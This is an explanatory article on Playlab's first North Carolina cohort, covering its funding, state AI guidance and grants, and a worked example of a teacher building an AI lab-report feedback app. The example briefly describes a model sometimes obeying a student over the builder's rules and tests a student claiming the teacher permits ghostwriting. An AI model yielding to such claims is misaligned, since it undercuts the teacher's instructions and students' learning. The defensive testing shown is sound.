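# Playlab's North Carolina Cohort: Teachers and Students Building Their Own AI Tools

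## What was launched in North Carolina, and who runs it

Playlab is an American education nonprofit whose website lets teachers and students build their own artificial intelligence (AI) tools without writing code. On October 7, 2026, EdNC, a nonprofit online newspaper that covers education in North Carolina, reported that Playlab had launched its first cohort in the state. A cohort here is a group of schools or educators who go through a training program together. According to *Playlab launches inaugural cohort in NC* (Archer, 2026), Playlab is partnering with school districts, the local bodies that run most American public schools, and both educators and students will learn to design and build custom AI tools.

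Districts usually bring AI into schools by buying a tool that a vendor designed for many schools, such as MagicSchool or Khan Academy's tutor, and showing staff how to use it. With Playlab, teachers and students design the tools themselves, which is more work for them. Whether that work is worthwhile depends on how well the tools teach, what people learn about AI by making them, and whether children can use them safely.

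### What the participants will be making

Every Playlab tool runs on a language model, an AI system that produces a reply to the text a person gives it. ChatGPT and Claude are well-known examples. To make a language model, a company has a program repeatedly predict the next word or fragment of a word in an enormous quantity of text. After each round of predictions, the program adjusts its internal numbers to make later predictions slightly better. The company then trains the model further on examples of good answers, so that it responds to a question instead of merely continuing it. When a student types something in, the model calculates how likely each possible next fragment is, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the reply is complete.

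That basic procedure doesn't include looking up facts, so a model can produce a false sentence as smoothly as a true one. Many products now add a search step or a set of documents, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. The procedure also makes the reply depend heavily on the text that comes before it. Suppose a ninth grader asks what caused the Civil War. A model that receives only the question will probably produce a short essay. If the question follows instructions to help ninth graders and ask them one question at a time, the model will probably reply with a question.

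On Playlab, an app is a language model with written instructions, optional reference documents and settings, packaged for one task. The builder doesn't train a model or write code. Playlab (2025) describes the method as writing "plain English prompts". A teacher who can write a clear assignment sheet already has much of the skill.

The tools people build with Playlab vary widely. Nkomo Morris, who teaches special education at a New York City public school, made a chatbot that helps social studies teachers plan activities and games, according to The Hechinger Report's *What teachers want from AI*. Students made Civic Lens, an app that helps people compare how different news outlets cover the same story. The education blogger Kelly Tenkely singles it out for praise in iLearn Technology's *Playlab*. Playlab also pitches its platform for school operations and leadership, so "custom AI tools"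 in North Carolina could range from a writing coach to a tool that drafts bus notices.

### Who runs Playlab and who pays for it

Playlab is a 501(c)(3) charity, so it has no shareholders and generally pays no federal income tax on money from its charitable work. Its stated mission is for educators and students to shape AI as well as use it. Yusuf Ahmad, a co-founder, told The Hechinger Report that school districts should provide professional development for teachers. He may well be right, but Playlab provides professional development itself and could benefit if districts followed his advice.

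Playlab offers a website together with help in using it well. It describes the website as a technology platform where people and organizations create, use and share AI tools for education. The help includes working with schools and nonprofits on the design of their tools. A district that signs up for both also gets people to teach its staff, who are much harder to supply to a large number of schools than software is.

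In a February job advertisement, Playlab (2026) said that more than 40,000 educators had published apps on its site. This is the organization's own count, from a document meant to attract applicants. It measures publishing, so someone who makes one practice chatbot in a workshop and never opens it again may count the same as someone whose students use an app every week.

Playlab lists eleven organizations as users. They include the New York City Department of Education, which runs the country's largest school district, the Idaho Department of Education, and the Austin, Tempe and Lynwood districts. The list also includes networks such as KIPP, which runs charter schools (publicly funded schools that operate independently of the local district), and a few small schools. Playlab therefore has experience with big public systems, but none of the eleven is a North Carolina district.

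Some of Playlab's money comes from large foundations. In October 2025 the Gates Foundation committed $495,000 to Playlab over 11 months. The grant was meant to give instructional leaders in New York City easy-to-use AI tools to prepare them for NYC Solves, the city's program of shared math curricula (Gates Foundation, *Playlab*, 2025). It was due to end around the time the North Carolina cohort began, and its stated purpose did not cover North Carolina.

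The purpose of the Gates grant also doesn't quite fit Playlab's mission. Building a tool to help school leaders carry out a curriculum chosen at city level can be useful, but it is a different project from teaching teachers or fourteen-year-olds to decide what an AI tool should do. Playlab's platform supports both kinds of work, and a district could easily sign up for one and end up mostly with the other.

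### A representative for the Carolinas

Playlab has advertised for one person to support schools and districts across North and South Carolina and act as its "go-to expert" there. The advertisement, Playlab's *Learning Partner*, lists the job as remote, with Raleigh as its location.

The Learning Partner would lead the introduction of Playlab in districts across the two states. The job includes designing and running training in schools, coaching teachers individually or in teams, and working with them to build apps that fit the school's curriculum and teaching methods. The Learning Partner would also advise district leaders on where to start with AI, in teaching or administration, help them set goals and manage the change, and report to Playlab on what was and wasn't working. They would also help schools plan lessons for students in AI literacy, which is an understanding of how AI systems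 work, what they do badly and when to use them.

Playlab wanted someone who had worked in or with schools, had coached teachers, and could confidently explain tools like ChatGPT and Claude. Experience as an educator in the Carolinas, a strong local network and a second language, especially Spanish, were advantages. Playlab did not list programming skill, which fits the no-code idea and suggests that it expects more difficulty in persuading and coaching busy teachers than in the software.

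According to the advertisement, the Learning Partner's work would cover "partner-defined success", so each school or district would choose its own goals. That is sensible, because a rural elementary school and a large suburban high school have different problems, but it would make it harder to tell from the cohort whether the approach works. If one district wants students to understand AI and another wants to save its office staff time, both could report success without any common measure for comparing them.

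### What Playlab's training has involved elsewhere

Playlab's programs elsewhere range in length from a single session to two years, and North Carolina's cohort may not match any of them.

The shortest format is a workshop. At Bank Street College, a school of education in New York, more than 50 faculty and staff members tried AI tools and then built some of their own in one August session led by Playlab staff, according to the college's *Playlab Leads AI Workshop for Bank Street Educators*. A single session is enough to show people that they can make an app, but it leaves little time to test the app with students and fix its problems.

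In Tennessee the work was more spread out. The State Collaborative on Reforming Education (SCORE), an education nonprofit, set up a network whose members each chose an AI task force, and it planned three meetings for them. SCORE reports that Playlab led the hands-on part of the first meeting, covering how the technology works and what people can do with it. SCORE wants its members to begin with a problem they have in their teaching, then learn enough about AI to understand it, and only then ask whether a well-designed tool could help. This order is a sound precaution, because people who have just learned to build chatbots will tend to see uses for them everywhere, and starting from the problem leaves room to conclude that no AI tool is needed.

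New York City is a closer parallel to North Carolina because Playlab ran a cohort there too. In the fall of 2025, Playlab and Cornell Tech, Cornell University's technology campus in the city, launched the NYC AI Educator Innovation Cohort for middle school teachers and administrators. The local chapter of a computer science teachers' association announced it in *Welcome back! Opportunity from Playlab and Cornell Tech* (CSTA NYC, 2025). Schools paid nothing because the Robin Hood Foundation, a New York charity that fights poverty, covered the cost. Free places make it easy for schools to join, so a full cohort is weak evidence that districts would pay for the training without a donor.

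Playlab has a larger partnership with California's public two-year community colleges. More than 400 faculty, staff and administrators took part in a pilot, and a year later Playlab followed it with a "Refresh & Readiness" series that put participants into cohorts and met over Zoom. According to California Community Colleges, staff can build and share tools for teaching, student services and running the colleges, and the tools should be designed to work for students who are still learning English or are the first in their family to attend college. The colleges' return for a second round is a mildly good sign, because although institutions sometimes continue with things that don't work, they often let them lapse.

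Playlab's job advertisement of February 2026 announced a cohort lasting 24 months. Two school years would give teachers time to build an app, use it with one class, rewrite it over the summer and try again with the next class. Running a cohort for that long also requires staff, and the advertised salary for the job was $150,000 to $180,000.

Most of this training is for adults. For students, Playlab mainly offers free teaching materials, which Tenkely described in November 2026. Teachers can choose between a seven-lesson unit and shorter "build-a-thons", events where students make apps quickly, and other activities involve families. Students build, test and refine an app, which is meant to show them what AI can and cannot do. Tenkely is enthusiastic, and she says she heard of the materials through a friend, Colleen Broderick, Playlab's lead learning designer. Her post is a good guide to what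 the materials contain, but it is weak evidence that they work, and it includes no test results.

The rest of the training record has the same gap. The figures of 50 people at Bank Street, 400 in California and 40,000 app publishers count participants, but don't measure what happened afterward in a classroom. The North Carolina cohort also includes students from the start, while most of Playlab's experience in these programs is with their teachers.

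### What North Carolina was already doing

North Carolina already had guidance on AI in schools when the cohort began. The North Carolina Department of Public Instruction (NCDPI), the state agency for public schools, released it in 2024. ABC11's *NC educators navigate AI's role in education* (2026) notes that the state was among the first in the country to issue such guidance. NCDPI's *North Carolina AI guidance* offers recommendations and considerations to help schools bring in generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or other material) responsibly and to guide the teaching of AI literacy. The department arranged them under the five focus areas of its existing Digital Learning Plan, making AI part of the state's general policy on school technology. Districts kept a good deal of freedom over what to do about AI.

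The guidance has since grown. *Digital Learning in North Carolina* (May 2026) devotes 43 pages to the AI guidelines and 16 to the Digital Learning Plan. It also includes 16 pages of draft guidelines on screen time. A district that adopts both sets of guidelines will have to decide how much screen time to allow for projects like building an app.

NCDPI has also tried to involve teachers and students directly. During the 2024–25 school year it ran a series of Wednesday webinars on AI for educators and education leaders across the state. It has also held an AI "Solve-A-Thon", a contest in which student teams proposed or built solutions. NCDPI's *AI Resources* lists the winners of the state final as teams from Cabarrus County Schools (first), Pine Lake Preparatory (second) and Cumberland County Schools (third). So some North Carolina students had already tried designing AI solutions, at least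 for a contest, before Playlab's cohort began.

In September 2025 the department announced the AI Innovation Index, a way to track schools' progress with AI. In districts and charter schools that choose to take part, staff and students answer a survey twice a year, and senior leaders complete a short assessment of how well they follow good practice with AI. The department plans to break the results down by district, and by school where possible, and to compare the state with others (NCDPI, 2025).

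The index is limited because each survey has only four closed-ended questions, leaders rate themselves, and the districts that volunteer are probably already interested in AI. Still, if districts in the Playlab cohort also take part, their twice-yearly answers would show whether attitudes or habits shifted over the year, and the other participating districts would provide a rough comparison. The answers wouldn't show whether anyone learned more, and any shift might have causes other than Playlab.

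The state also awards competitive grants for teaching with technology through its Digital Learning Initiative, which the state legislature funds. In April 2026, NCDPI (2026) invited applications for up to $1.2 million in grants for the 2026–27 school year and reported that similar grants had totaled more than $10 million over the previous nine years. Districts could request up to $50,000 and charter schools up to $20,000. Applicants chose between training for educators and "innovative technologies". Those who chose technology had to include a training plan and explain how the work would continue after the grant, and the department would not pay for infrastructure alone. A project to teach staff to build AI tools could have fit either category.

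Plenty of schools wanted help with AI. Sipe (2026), in *Digital Learning Initiative Grants 2026-2027*, sorts the 76 applications by their main subject, and AI comes first by a long way with 26, just over a third. Robotics and coding is next with 11. Among the AI applications, AI literacy was the most common theme, with 15. Another 6 concerned productivity tools, 5 concerned feedback and 4 concerned coaching. (These add up to 30, so some applications presumably fell under two themes.)

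Very few applicants got anything. The department had allowed for up to ten new awards, and Sipe lists five, worth $217,425 together:

- Johnston County Schools, $50,000, for coaching teachers at four elementary schools in science-based projects that cross subject lines
- Research Triangle High School, $17,625, for an Advanced Placement (college-level) cybersecurity course in which student teams defend simulated networks
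- Asheville City Schools, $49,800, for training teachers to use classroom technology more deliberately
- Anson County Schools, $50,000, for turning a middle school media center into a space for making things
- Elizabeth City-Pasquotank Public Schools, $50,000, for a network of student drone teams

None of the five teaches anyone to build an AI tool. Only the cybersecurity course has AI in its description, where it runs the simulation. Asheville's project, if anything, leans away from AI. It aims to keep students working through problems themselves instead of handing the thinking to technology.

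Five awards drawn at random from the 76 applications would have included one or two AI projects on average, so a result of one, or even none, could easily be luck rather than a verdict against AI. The first group of reviewers scored the applications with identifying details removed, on nine criteria that included the quality of the plan, the budget and the evidence of need. An AI project could score poorly on any of these for reasons unrelated to AI.

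Most of this year's money was already promised to twelve districts and charter schools with grants from earlier rounds. They share $1,000,701 of the total and bring the number of recipients to the seventeen that NCDPI announced. Chatham County, one of the twelve, won $265,000 over three years for training and events about AI, according to Chatham News + Record's *Chatham schools get $265K digital learning grant*. Guilford County, another of the twelve, planned in an earlier round for eighth-grade science teachers at six middle schools to create at least 16 virtual reality lessons. That round also paid for custom AI tools for teaching and planning, as GovTech's *North Carolina Digital Learning Grants Fund K-12 Innovation* reports. The idea that teachers should make their own digital materials was therefore familiar in North Carolina, and the state had funded it.

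WSOC-TV's *NC schools receive over $1M to help with digital teaching, learning initiatives* (2026) reported the 2026–27 awards on September 22, and EdNC reported Playlab's launch about two weeks later. Each district or charter school could apply only once, so at least 25 of them had applied for a new state grant for an AI project and been turned down. A nonprofit offering to teach staff and students to build AI tools would appeal to a school in that position, particularly if a donor paid. Sipe does not mention Playlab, however, and the cohort may have drawn on quite different districts. Even a state grant would have paid for little of Playlab's longest training, a two-year program on which the salary range for one employee starts at three times the most that a North Carolina district could have won.

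## How an app is built on Playlab

Teachers and students in the North Carolina districts will make apps in much the same way, whatever kind of training their districts get. The builder chooses a problem, names the app, writes its instructions, attaches references (documents the app can use), picks a language model, and tests the app by chatting with it. The builder then publishes the app and keeps revising it as people use it.

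The example here is an imaginary teacher, Ms. Rivera, who teaches eighth-grade science to 120 students. They have just timed how long a fizzing tablet takes to dissolve in water at three temperatures, and she wants an app that comments on their lab reports without rewriting them. Her app, her test messages and the faulty replies are also imaginary, but the faults are common.

### The problem, the name and the instructions

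According to Gudenkauf (2026), in a set of training slides titled *Hands-on with AI Tools*, a builder needs "a real problem and the willingness to try", but no engineering team. Gudenkauf is Playlab's Learning Partner for Texas, the same job that Playlab advertised for the Carolinas. One of her examples is an app built by the chief academic officer of Wayside Schools, a Texas network of five schools. Wayside's teachers had good curriculum materials but weren't using them, because the materials were dense and the teachers had little time. The app draws on the curriculum to help with lesson plans. A builder can work out which documents to attach and what the app should produce from the problem "Teachers don't have time to digest this curriculum", whereas "Teachers need help with planning" would have been too vague to build from.

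Commenting on 120 drafts at five minutes each would take Ms. Rivera ten hours, so her students get comments only on the final version, when it's too late to use them. She wants each student to hear about one or two weaknesses while there is still time to fix them. She doesn't want the app to write anything for the students, because they learn what their data means by writing the conclusion. Before building anything, she should ask whether a checklist and a classmate's feedback would be enough. They might be, but a classmate often can't tell when a conclusion doesn't follow from the numbers, so she goes ahead with the app.

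Ms. Rivera names the app "Lab Report Questions" rather than the more obvious "Lab Report Helper", which would encourage students to hand the work over to it. Playlab also lets builders add a welcome message and "starter inputs", a short form that people fill in before the chat begins. She could use the form to ask which part of the report a student wants to discuss.

Then she writes the instructions, which commonly have three parts. The background describes the users and their task, the workflow sets out the steps, and the last part gives rules. The model may fail to follow these rules, so calling them "guardrails", as many people do, makes them sound stronger than they are. A real guardrail is a separate mechanism that detects or blocks content, and it can still work when the model makes a mistake.

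Her first draft is short:

> Background: You help eighth-grade science students improve their lab reports. They have just timed how long a fizzing tablet takes to dissolve in water at three temperatures.
>
> Workflow: Ask the student to paste in a draft. Compare it with the attached rubric. Give helpful feedback on the question, the data and the conclusion.
>
> Guidelines: Be friendly and encouraging. Do not rewrite the report.

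Most teachers would find this clear. A substitute teacher could probably work from it because they would guess what Ms. Rivera meant by "helpful", but a model may apply a quite different meaning.

### References and the choice of model

Ms. Rivera attaches her one-page rubric, the lab handout and the textbook unit on dissolving. A school or district can keep a central library of references so that its builders don't each have to upload the same standards. Playlab also has ready-made connections to some material, including state academic standards and the Illustrative Mathematics curriculum.

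Next she chooses a model. Playlab says that it supports most models on the market and that users don't need extra licenses for them, although a school or district can limit the choice. A reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it replies, would be more likely than a small, fast model to spot a mistake in a data table. But it is usually slower, and a class of thirty eighth graders may lose focus while they wait.

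Playlab also has a variability setting, which runs from consistent to creative. Such settings usually control how often the model picks less likely text. High variability suits an app that suggests story ideas. Ms. Rivera wants low variability for comments that follow a rubric, so that two students with the same weakness get similar advice.

### What happens when a student types a message

Suppose a student pastes in a 400-word report, gets a 140-word reply, and then types, "What should I fix first?" The question alone isn't enough for a sensible answer, so Playlab gives the model a longer text that combines the app's instructions, any relevant text from the references, the conversation so far and the new message. With about 60 words of instructions and a 300-word rubric, the total comes to around 900 words.

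Playlab sends this text to the model, which usually runs on another company's computers, and shows the model's reply to the student. Automated moderation checks both the student's message and the reply. When the student writes again, Playlab sends the text again with the reply and the new message added, because the model generally keeps nothing from one reply to the next. An optional memory feature lets an app keep selected information, presumably by adding saved notes to the text.

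Ms. Rivera changes only the text the model receives and does not retrain the model itself. While it comments on a lab report for her, the same model may be helping someone else with a tax form, and her rubric does not affect the help that person gets.

This makes revision easy. If she changes a line of her instructions, the new version can apply to the next message without new training. But the app won't improve by itself. If it gives her first class bad advice, it will probably give her fifth class similar advice unless she changes something.

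Because the model generates the app's responses, a different model can change the app's behavior even if the instructions stay the same. An instruction to give "helpful feedback" might produce two questions from one model and ten corrections from another. Ms. Rivera might have to switch models because her district disables the one she chose or the company behind it retires it. She should keep her test messages and run them again whenever the model changes.

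The model can also fail to follow her instructions. Companies train models to do what people ask, and a student may ask for something that Ms. Rivera has forbidden. The model will usually follow her rule, but sometimes it will do what the student asks. The risk tends to grow in a long conversation, where a few lines of rules are followed by several pages of chat. Newer models are much better at following rules than those of a few years ago, but they still aren't reliable enough for a teacher to assume that they always will.

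### How the app finds text in the references

A model can use a reference only if the relevant text is in its input. A one-page rubric easily fits in full. A textbook unit might fit too, but sending all of it with every message would be slow and wasteful, and the model could miss the paragraph that mattered. Apps with long references therefore need a way to find the right passages.

The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In its basic form, a program cuts the documents into short passages, compares each one with the user's message, and adds the closest matches to the model's input. It can miss the relevant passage when students and documents use different words, such as when a student asks "Is my ending ok" and the rubric entry is about supporting a claim with evidence.

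Playlab also offers what it calls an agentic search tool, which it says gives "more precise and contextual access" to uploaded documents. In agentic search generally, the model writes its own search query, reads the results and can search again before it replies. For example, it could turn "is my ending ok" into a search for the rubric's standards for conclusions. Builders can also "pin" critical files, which presumably means the model always sees them without having to search. Ms. Rivera pins the rubric because it matters for every reply, and lets the app search the textbook unit when needed.

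References make invented answers less common. Cohere's *Documents and Citations* says that RAG "substantially reduces this problem". Cohere sells language models and has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because copying a fact from a page is easier than recalling it. Errors can still occur if the search returns the wrong passage, the model misreads the right one, or the document is out of date.

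The hardest questions are those the documents don't cover. If a student asks how many points a late report loses and the rubric doesn't mention lateness, the model may make up a believable penalty that Ms. Rivera has never used. She adds a line: "If the rubric does not answer a question about grades, tell the student to ask Ms. Rivera." That should prevent most such mistakes, but the model won't always follow this guideline either.

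### Three test messages

Ms. Rivera now tests the app in the chat panel, playing the part of her students. She begins with a draft that a student who has tried would write. Its conclusion reads, "The hot water was fastest because heat makes it go more." The app returns nine suggestions, about everything from the title to the units. The last is to write that hotter water molecules move faster and break up the tablet more quickly.

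The nine suggestions are scientifically sound, but they are poor feedback because nine is too many for most 13-year-olds and the ninth gives away the one idea that the student needed to work out. Yet the app arguably followed its instructions to give helpful feedback and not rewrite the report.

The fault is in her wording, so she replaces "Give helpful feedback" with more exact instructions: "Name one strength and one thing to fix. Quote the student's own words and ask a question about them. Never write a sentence that the student could paste into the report. If an example would help, take it from a different experiment." Playlab advises builders to "fix at the point of error", which here means changing the line that caused the trouble. Adding a general instruction at the end to be less helpful would probably do little.

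Her second test message is "just write it for me". The app declines but offers "a template to get you started", which is a complete conclusion with two blanks for the numbers. She adds a rule: "If a student asks you to write any part of the report, decline in one sentence and ask what they noticed in their results. Do not offer a template or an outline. Do the same if they ask again or say that their teacher allows it." She tests the last part by typing that Ms. Rivera said it was fine.

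She could also use Playlab's feature for controlling when an app gives direct answers and when it gives guidance. But her strict new rule could lead the app to refuse to give sentence starters, which teachers often provide to students who are still learning English. She may decide to allow starters for those students, which would require another line of instructions and another test.

The third test has an error in the data. The student's table lists times of 24, 26 and 25 seconds for the three trials in hot water, but the student gives the average as 35 seconds instead of 25. The average for room-temperature water was 34 seconds, so the student concludes that heating the water made no real difference. The app's feedback includes praise for the clear table and a comment that the conclusion "matches your data".

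The conclusion matches the student's averages, but one of the averages is wrong. The best models of late 2026 would very probably catch this without help, but a small, fast model might not, especially with instructions to be encouraging. Ms. Rivera adds this instruction: "Before you comment on a conclusion, recalculate every average with the Python tool. If one is wrong, say which row to check, but do not give the right number."

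Playlab lets apps run short programs in Python, a programming language. With a tool like this, the model writes a few lines of code, a separate program runs them, and the result is added to the model's input before it writes the reply. The arithmetic is then exact, but the model can still copy a number wrongly from the student's table or fail to use the tool at all.

After this change she reruns the first two tests, because a new rule can interfere with an old one. Her app now names only one thing to fix, so in a report with an untidy title and a wrong average, it could pick the title and not mention the average. She adds a rule that errors in the data come first.

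She should also run each test several times, though a few good replies in a row can't rule out an uncommon fault. Suppose the app still writes a student's conclusion in one in twenty conversations. If she tries it three times, there is an 86% chance (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95) that she'll see nothing wrong. If each of her 120 students then has one conversation with it, about six will get a conclusion they didn't write.

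### Publishing, sharing and remixing

A new app on Playlab is private to its builder and the administrators of the builder's school or organization. To let students use it, Ms. Rivera publishes it, sets who can see it and shares it with a space (also called a "workspace"), which might hold one class. She can add other people as editors, who can change the app, or as viewers, and she can remove their access later.

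Each space also has four switches that control whether members can build apps, see one another's apps, share outside the space and manage their own apps. A teacher could turn building off for a class that only needs comments on lab reports and turn it on for a class learning to design apps.

Ms. Rivera can add the same app to all her classes at once. Playlab keeps each class's activity separate, but when she updates the app, the change reaches every class. This saves work, though it also applies to bad edits, which could arrive in the middle of a lesson. Trying a large change on a private copy first would be safer.

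She learns the most after students start using the app, because she can read their conversations. She may find that many students paste in only their conclusion, which leaves the app with no data to check it against. Adding a line that asks for the table would fix that. Playlab can also assess conversations against measures that the builder defines. A good measure here would be whether the reply contains any sentence that a student could paste into the report. This is better than asking whether the reply was helpful, because a reply that did the student's work might score well on that.

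Other teachers can remix the app, which means copying it and changing the copy. In October 2025, people could use or remix more than 60,000 apps on the site, according to Playlab's *Build AI Tools for Your Context* (2025). The figure doesn't show how many of them are good, but adapting even a mediocre app can be better than starting from scratch.

If a seventh-grade teacher remixes Lab Report Questions for an experiment on plant growth, the rules against writing for students can stay. The background and references need to change, and the teacher should check whether the rule about averages still makes sense. A remix is a separate app, so if Ms. Rivera later fixes a serious fault in the original, the copy will still have it. Teachers who want her corrections can use her app directly. Playlab also has "Collections", sets of apps that people can share across an organization, and everyone who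 receives one gets the updates.

Playlab's AI-assisted builder offers suggestions and can automate some of the work of making and improving an app. It should help people who don't know how to start, and it may cover things that a beginner would forget. But Ms. Rivera would still have to tell it that her students mix up averages and that she allows sentence starters for some of them. AI-written instructions also tend to be long and sound thorough, which can tempt builders to skip the tests.

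### Compared with software that AI writes

By late 2026, people who can't program can also have AI write ordinary software for them. Szeto (2026), in *I Still Do Not Know How to Code*, describes getting lost in a high school computer science course soon after the first exercise and avoiding code for years. With AI's help, Szeto now has a working script for a tedious administrative task. Szeto had to describe the problem clearly, follow directions and ask a lot of questions, and building an app on Playlab takes much the same skills.

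AI coding agents go further by writing a program, running it and correcting its errors. In *Your first app*, a tutorial from Replit, which sells such an agent, a beginner describes a site where people sign up for workshops, the agent builds it, and the beginner tests it and asks for changes. The first version is deliberately basic, but the tutorial then suggests adding accounts, a database, payments and calendar connections. Anthropic's *Use artifacts to visualize and create AI apps* gives the example of a parent who describes a game in which children fight monsters by solving multiplication problems and has a working prototype a few messages later.

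An agent like this could build Ms. Rivera a simulated beaker with a temperature slider, or a page where all 120 students enter their times and see them on one graph. Her Playlab app could probably draw a graph from numbers one student pastes into the chat, but the shared page would need a database and a screen of its own.

Ordinary software is also more predictable. A correct formula for averages gives the right answer every time, and no student can persuade the software to give a different one. But simple code can't judge whether "heat makes it go more" explains anything. A coded site would need a language model for that, and it would then have the same faults that Ms. Rivera found in her tests.

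If she built her own software, someone would also have to run the site, manage the students' accounts, protect their data and fix the software when it broke, perhaps after she had moved to another school. Playlab does much of this work but gives builders less control. Educate!, an education nonprofit, calls Playlab "intentionally simple" and warns that it has no complex tool for designing screens. The nonprofit has used Playlab to try out ideas before moving them to "more robust paid platforms".

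Playlab has been moving beyond plain chat and now advertises "chat-based and interactive apps". Its apps can draw accurate math diagrams, edit documents, make images and analyze data with Python. A teacher at a Bronx high school says on Playlab's home page that his students create their own interactive apps, which could be similar to what a coding agent makes.

Playlab probably doesn't write or host standalone software, at least not yet. Its documentation index from mid-2026 has more than 100 entries, but none covers this, and neither does its list of new features from late September. The Python tool comes closest because the model writes code for it, but that code only runs inside the conversation, to analyze data or produce a file. If Ms. Rivera wants the beaker with the slider, she will probably need a coding agent.

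## Four views on teachers and students building AI tools

Ms. Rivera put a lot of work into an app that comments on one lab report. Some educators would call that a good use of her time. Others would tell her to use a product her district had already bought. Others would say her students could learn more about AI by training a small model themselves, and some would rather 13-year-olds wrote up their experiments without any AI.

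Each of these views has serious supporters, and in North Carolina those supporters are competing for the same time in the school day and, to some extent, the same money.

### Build your own

The first argument for building is local knowledge. Nkomo Morris, the New York special education teacher with the social studies chatbot, complained to The Hechinger Report that companies often try to sell schools technology without knowing much about the people who will use it. Teachers know their students and their building, she said, so they can make things "very tailored to the needs that we have". Ms. Rivera, for example, has seen an eighth grader average three numbers and get an answer bigger than any of them, so she can write a rule about that mistake in a minute. A company that sells to thousands of schools would have to hear about the problem, decide that enough customers had it, and fix it in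 a later version.

Daniel Whitlock makes a similar point. As vice principal of Gilroy Prep, a California charter school, he led a team that built AI tools. He said in Education Week (2025) that the great benefit was that schools could now "adapt our tech to meet students and staff where they're at", when before they had to adapt to each new platform. Yusuf Ahmad, Playlab's co-founder, describes it as a change of mindset: "You can bend this technology, you can adapt it to meet your needs."

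Builders also argue that people who make a tool, whatever its quality, find out what it can't do. In slides for a July 2026 session in Texas, Playlab (2026) urges school leaders to build something, however small, because "You can't write good AI policy from the outside." Tim Torres, the Bronx teacher whose students make interactive apps, says on Playlab's home page that with such a project "now the kid has to be a critical thinker".

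Either argument can hold without the other. A teacher might learn a lot from building an app that never works well enough to give to a class, or might build an excellent app for the school without learning anything new. A district that wants better lessons should therefore judge a workshop by different results than one that wants people to understand AI.

The argument from local knowledge also assumes that a teacher who knows the problem will recognize a good remedy. That is often true, but Ms. Rivera's first draft gave a student nine suggestions at once, and she fixed it only because she thought that was too many. A teacher who believed more feedback is always better would have published it.

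It also assumes that a fair number of teachers will build apps, or at least remix them with some care. If a teacher uses a stranger's app unchanged, Morris's complaint about companies would apply to that app too, because it was made for students at another school.

### From Papert's turtle to Playlab

The idea that people learn by making things is old in educational computing, and Ahmad came to Playlab from that tradition. Its central figure is Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with the psychologist Jean Piaget on how children come to understand mathematics. Papert also co-invented Logo, a programming language for children. According to Kahn and Winters (2021), he set up the Logo Group within MIT's AI laboratory, and Logo was based on Lisp, the first prominent AI programming language.

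Papert contrasted two views of education, according to *Our Roots* by Constructing Modern Knowledge, a training organization that grew out of his conversations with the educator Gary Stager. Instructionism treats learning as the result of teaching, so the way to increase learning is to teach better. Constructionism holds that learners build knowledge for themselves. In a 1991 definition, Papert and Idit Harel added that this goes especially well when the learner is "consciously engaged in constructing a public entity", meaning something other people can look at and discuss.

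Logo shows how this is supposed to work. A child steers a "turtle" that draws a line as it moves, and can make a square by typing "forward 50, right 90" four times. Suppose the child then wants a triangle with equal sides. Its corners measure 60 degrees, so the child types "forward 50, right 60" three times, and the turtle draws half a hexagon. The number after "right" sets how far the turtle changes direction, so it has to turn 120 degrees at each corner to close the triangle. The child can see the mistake on the screen without anyone marking it wrong, and has a reason to work out what caused it.

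Ahmad came across these ideas in Africa, where he helped launch the African Leadership University. He and his colleagues adapted a university computer science course that opened with Scratch, a children's programming language from Mitchel Resnick's group at MIT. In *Building a New Learning Environment with AI*, he told Shulman that far more of their students, many of whom had nontraditional backgrounds, stayed in the course when they tried Scratch. In 2018 he went to MIT to work with Resnick, who holds a professorship named after Papert. Ahmad says that many of the ideas behind Playlab come from the lab's playful habit of trying things out.

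In his master's thesis, *Tools that lower the floors, widen the walls, and raise the ceilings*, which Resnick advised, Ahmad (2020) extended the idea from children to their teachers. He described a "stark tension" between teachers' creative work and the inflexible tools they often use for it. Playlab, which he and Ian Serlin launched in late 2023, looks very much like an attempt to resolve that tension. Egoitz Etxeandia, Playlab's head of Europe, also compares remixing apps to the way children on Scratch copy and change one another's projects.

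Unlike an app built on a language model, Papert's turtle does exactly what the child types, so a half-drawn hexagon always means the instructions were wrong. A bad reply from a language model can come from a bad instruction, from chance, or from a weakness in the model that no rewording will fix. A student who changes a line and gets a better answer may have fixed the problem or just been lucky. People can learn from something this unpredictable, but they need to test each change several times, and most will need someone to explain what they are seeing.

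In an interview in *Designing Constructionist Futures* (2020), Resnick admits that his group's approach, which starts from what children want to make, can be hard to fit into the existing structures of schools. The North Carolina cohort will work within those structures, including class periods, a state curriculum and tests.

### Would schools depend less on vendors?

Playlab also warns that, if nothing changes, AI infrastructure, from the models to the applications, will be "built and owned by a few", who will put scale and revenue ahead of what students learn. It compares itself to public libraries, which spared people from having to buy or subscribe to every book. It says schools need public AI infrastructure that anyone can build on, alongside what private companies offer.

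The worry is reasonable because the vendor of a closed product can raise the price, drop a feature or redesign it in the middle of the school year, and a teacher who has planned lessons around it can do little. The vendor also decides what counts as good feedback on an essay. Klopfer and Bosch, two MIT researchers who apply Papert's ideas to AI, argue in *Centering Students in Learning About- and With- AI* that in most of today's AI products the technology sets the goals, when people should. They still think AI tutors should have a place in education. Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Field Tripping with AI* goes further, praising an educator who made his own app without waiting for a vendor and describing the teacher as "the person most qualified to design the tools".

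Moving to Playlab removes only some of a district's dependence, because the district would rely on Playlab for the website and on AI companies for the models. Playlab's partners include Google.org and AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, so it is close to the few owners it warns about. The library comparison is also generous, because taxpayers fund most public libraries and local governments usually answer for them, whereas Playlab is a private charity. If its donors lost interest, no town could vote to keep it open. Its nonprofit status doesn't set it apart from every vendor either, because Khan Academy is also a nonprofit.

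Playlab does make it easier to leave. Ms. Rivera's instructions are a few paragraphs of plain English, her references are her own documents, and Playlab assigns builders full rights to what they produce. She could paste it all into another company's chatbot builder in an afternoon. She would lose her settings and probably her classes' conversations, and would have to rerun her tests, but she would keep the part that took the most thought. A district that had bought a closed lab-report tool would have little to take with it. Playlab also lets builders choose among different companies' models, so a price rise at one company matters less.

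This is a good argument for tools that schools can take elsewhere, and it would apply equally to any other platform that let schools move their tools.

Leading Educators, a training nonprofit and Playlab partner, argues that school systems spend thousands of dollars on software whose effect in classrooms is unclear, while Playlab puts access ahead of profit. A cheap tool with an unclear effect is better than an expensive one, but building it takes hours of a teacher's time.

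### Use ready-made tools

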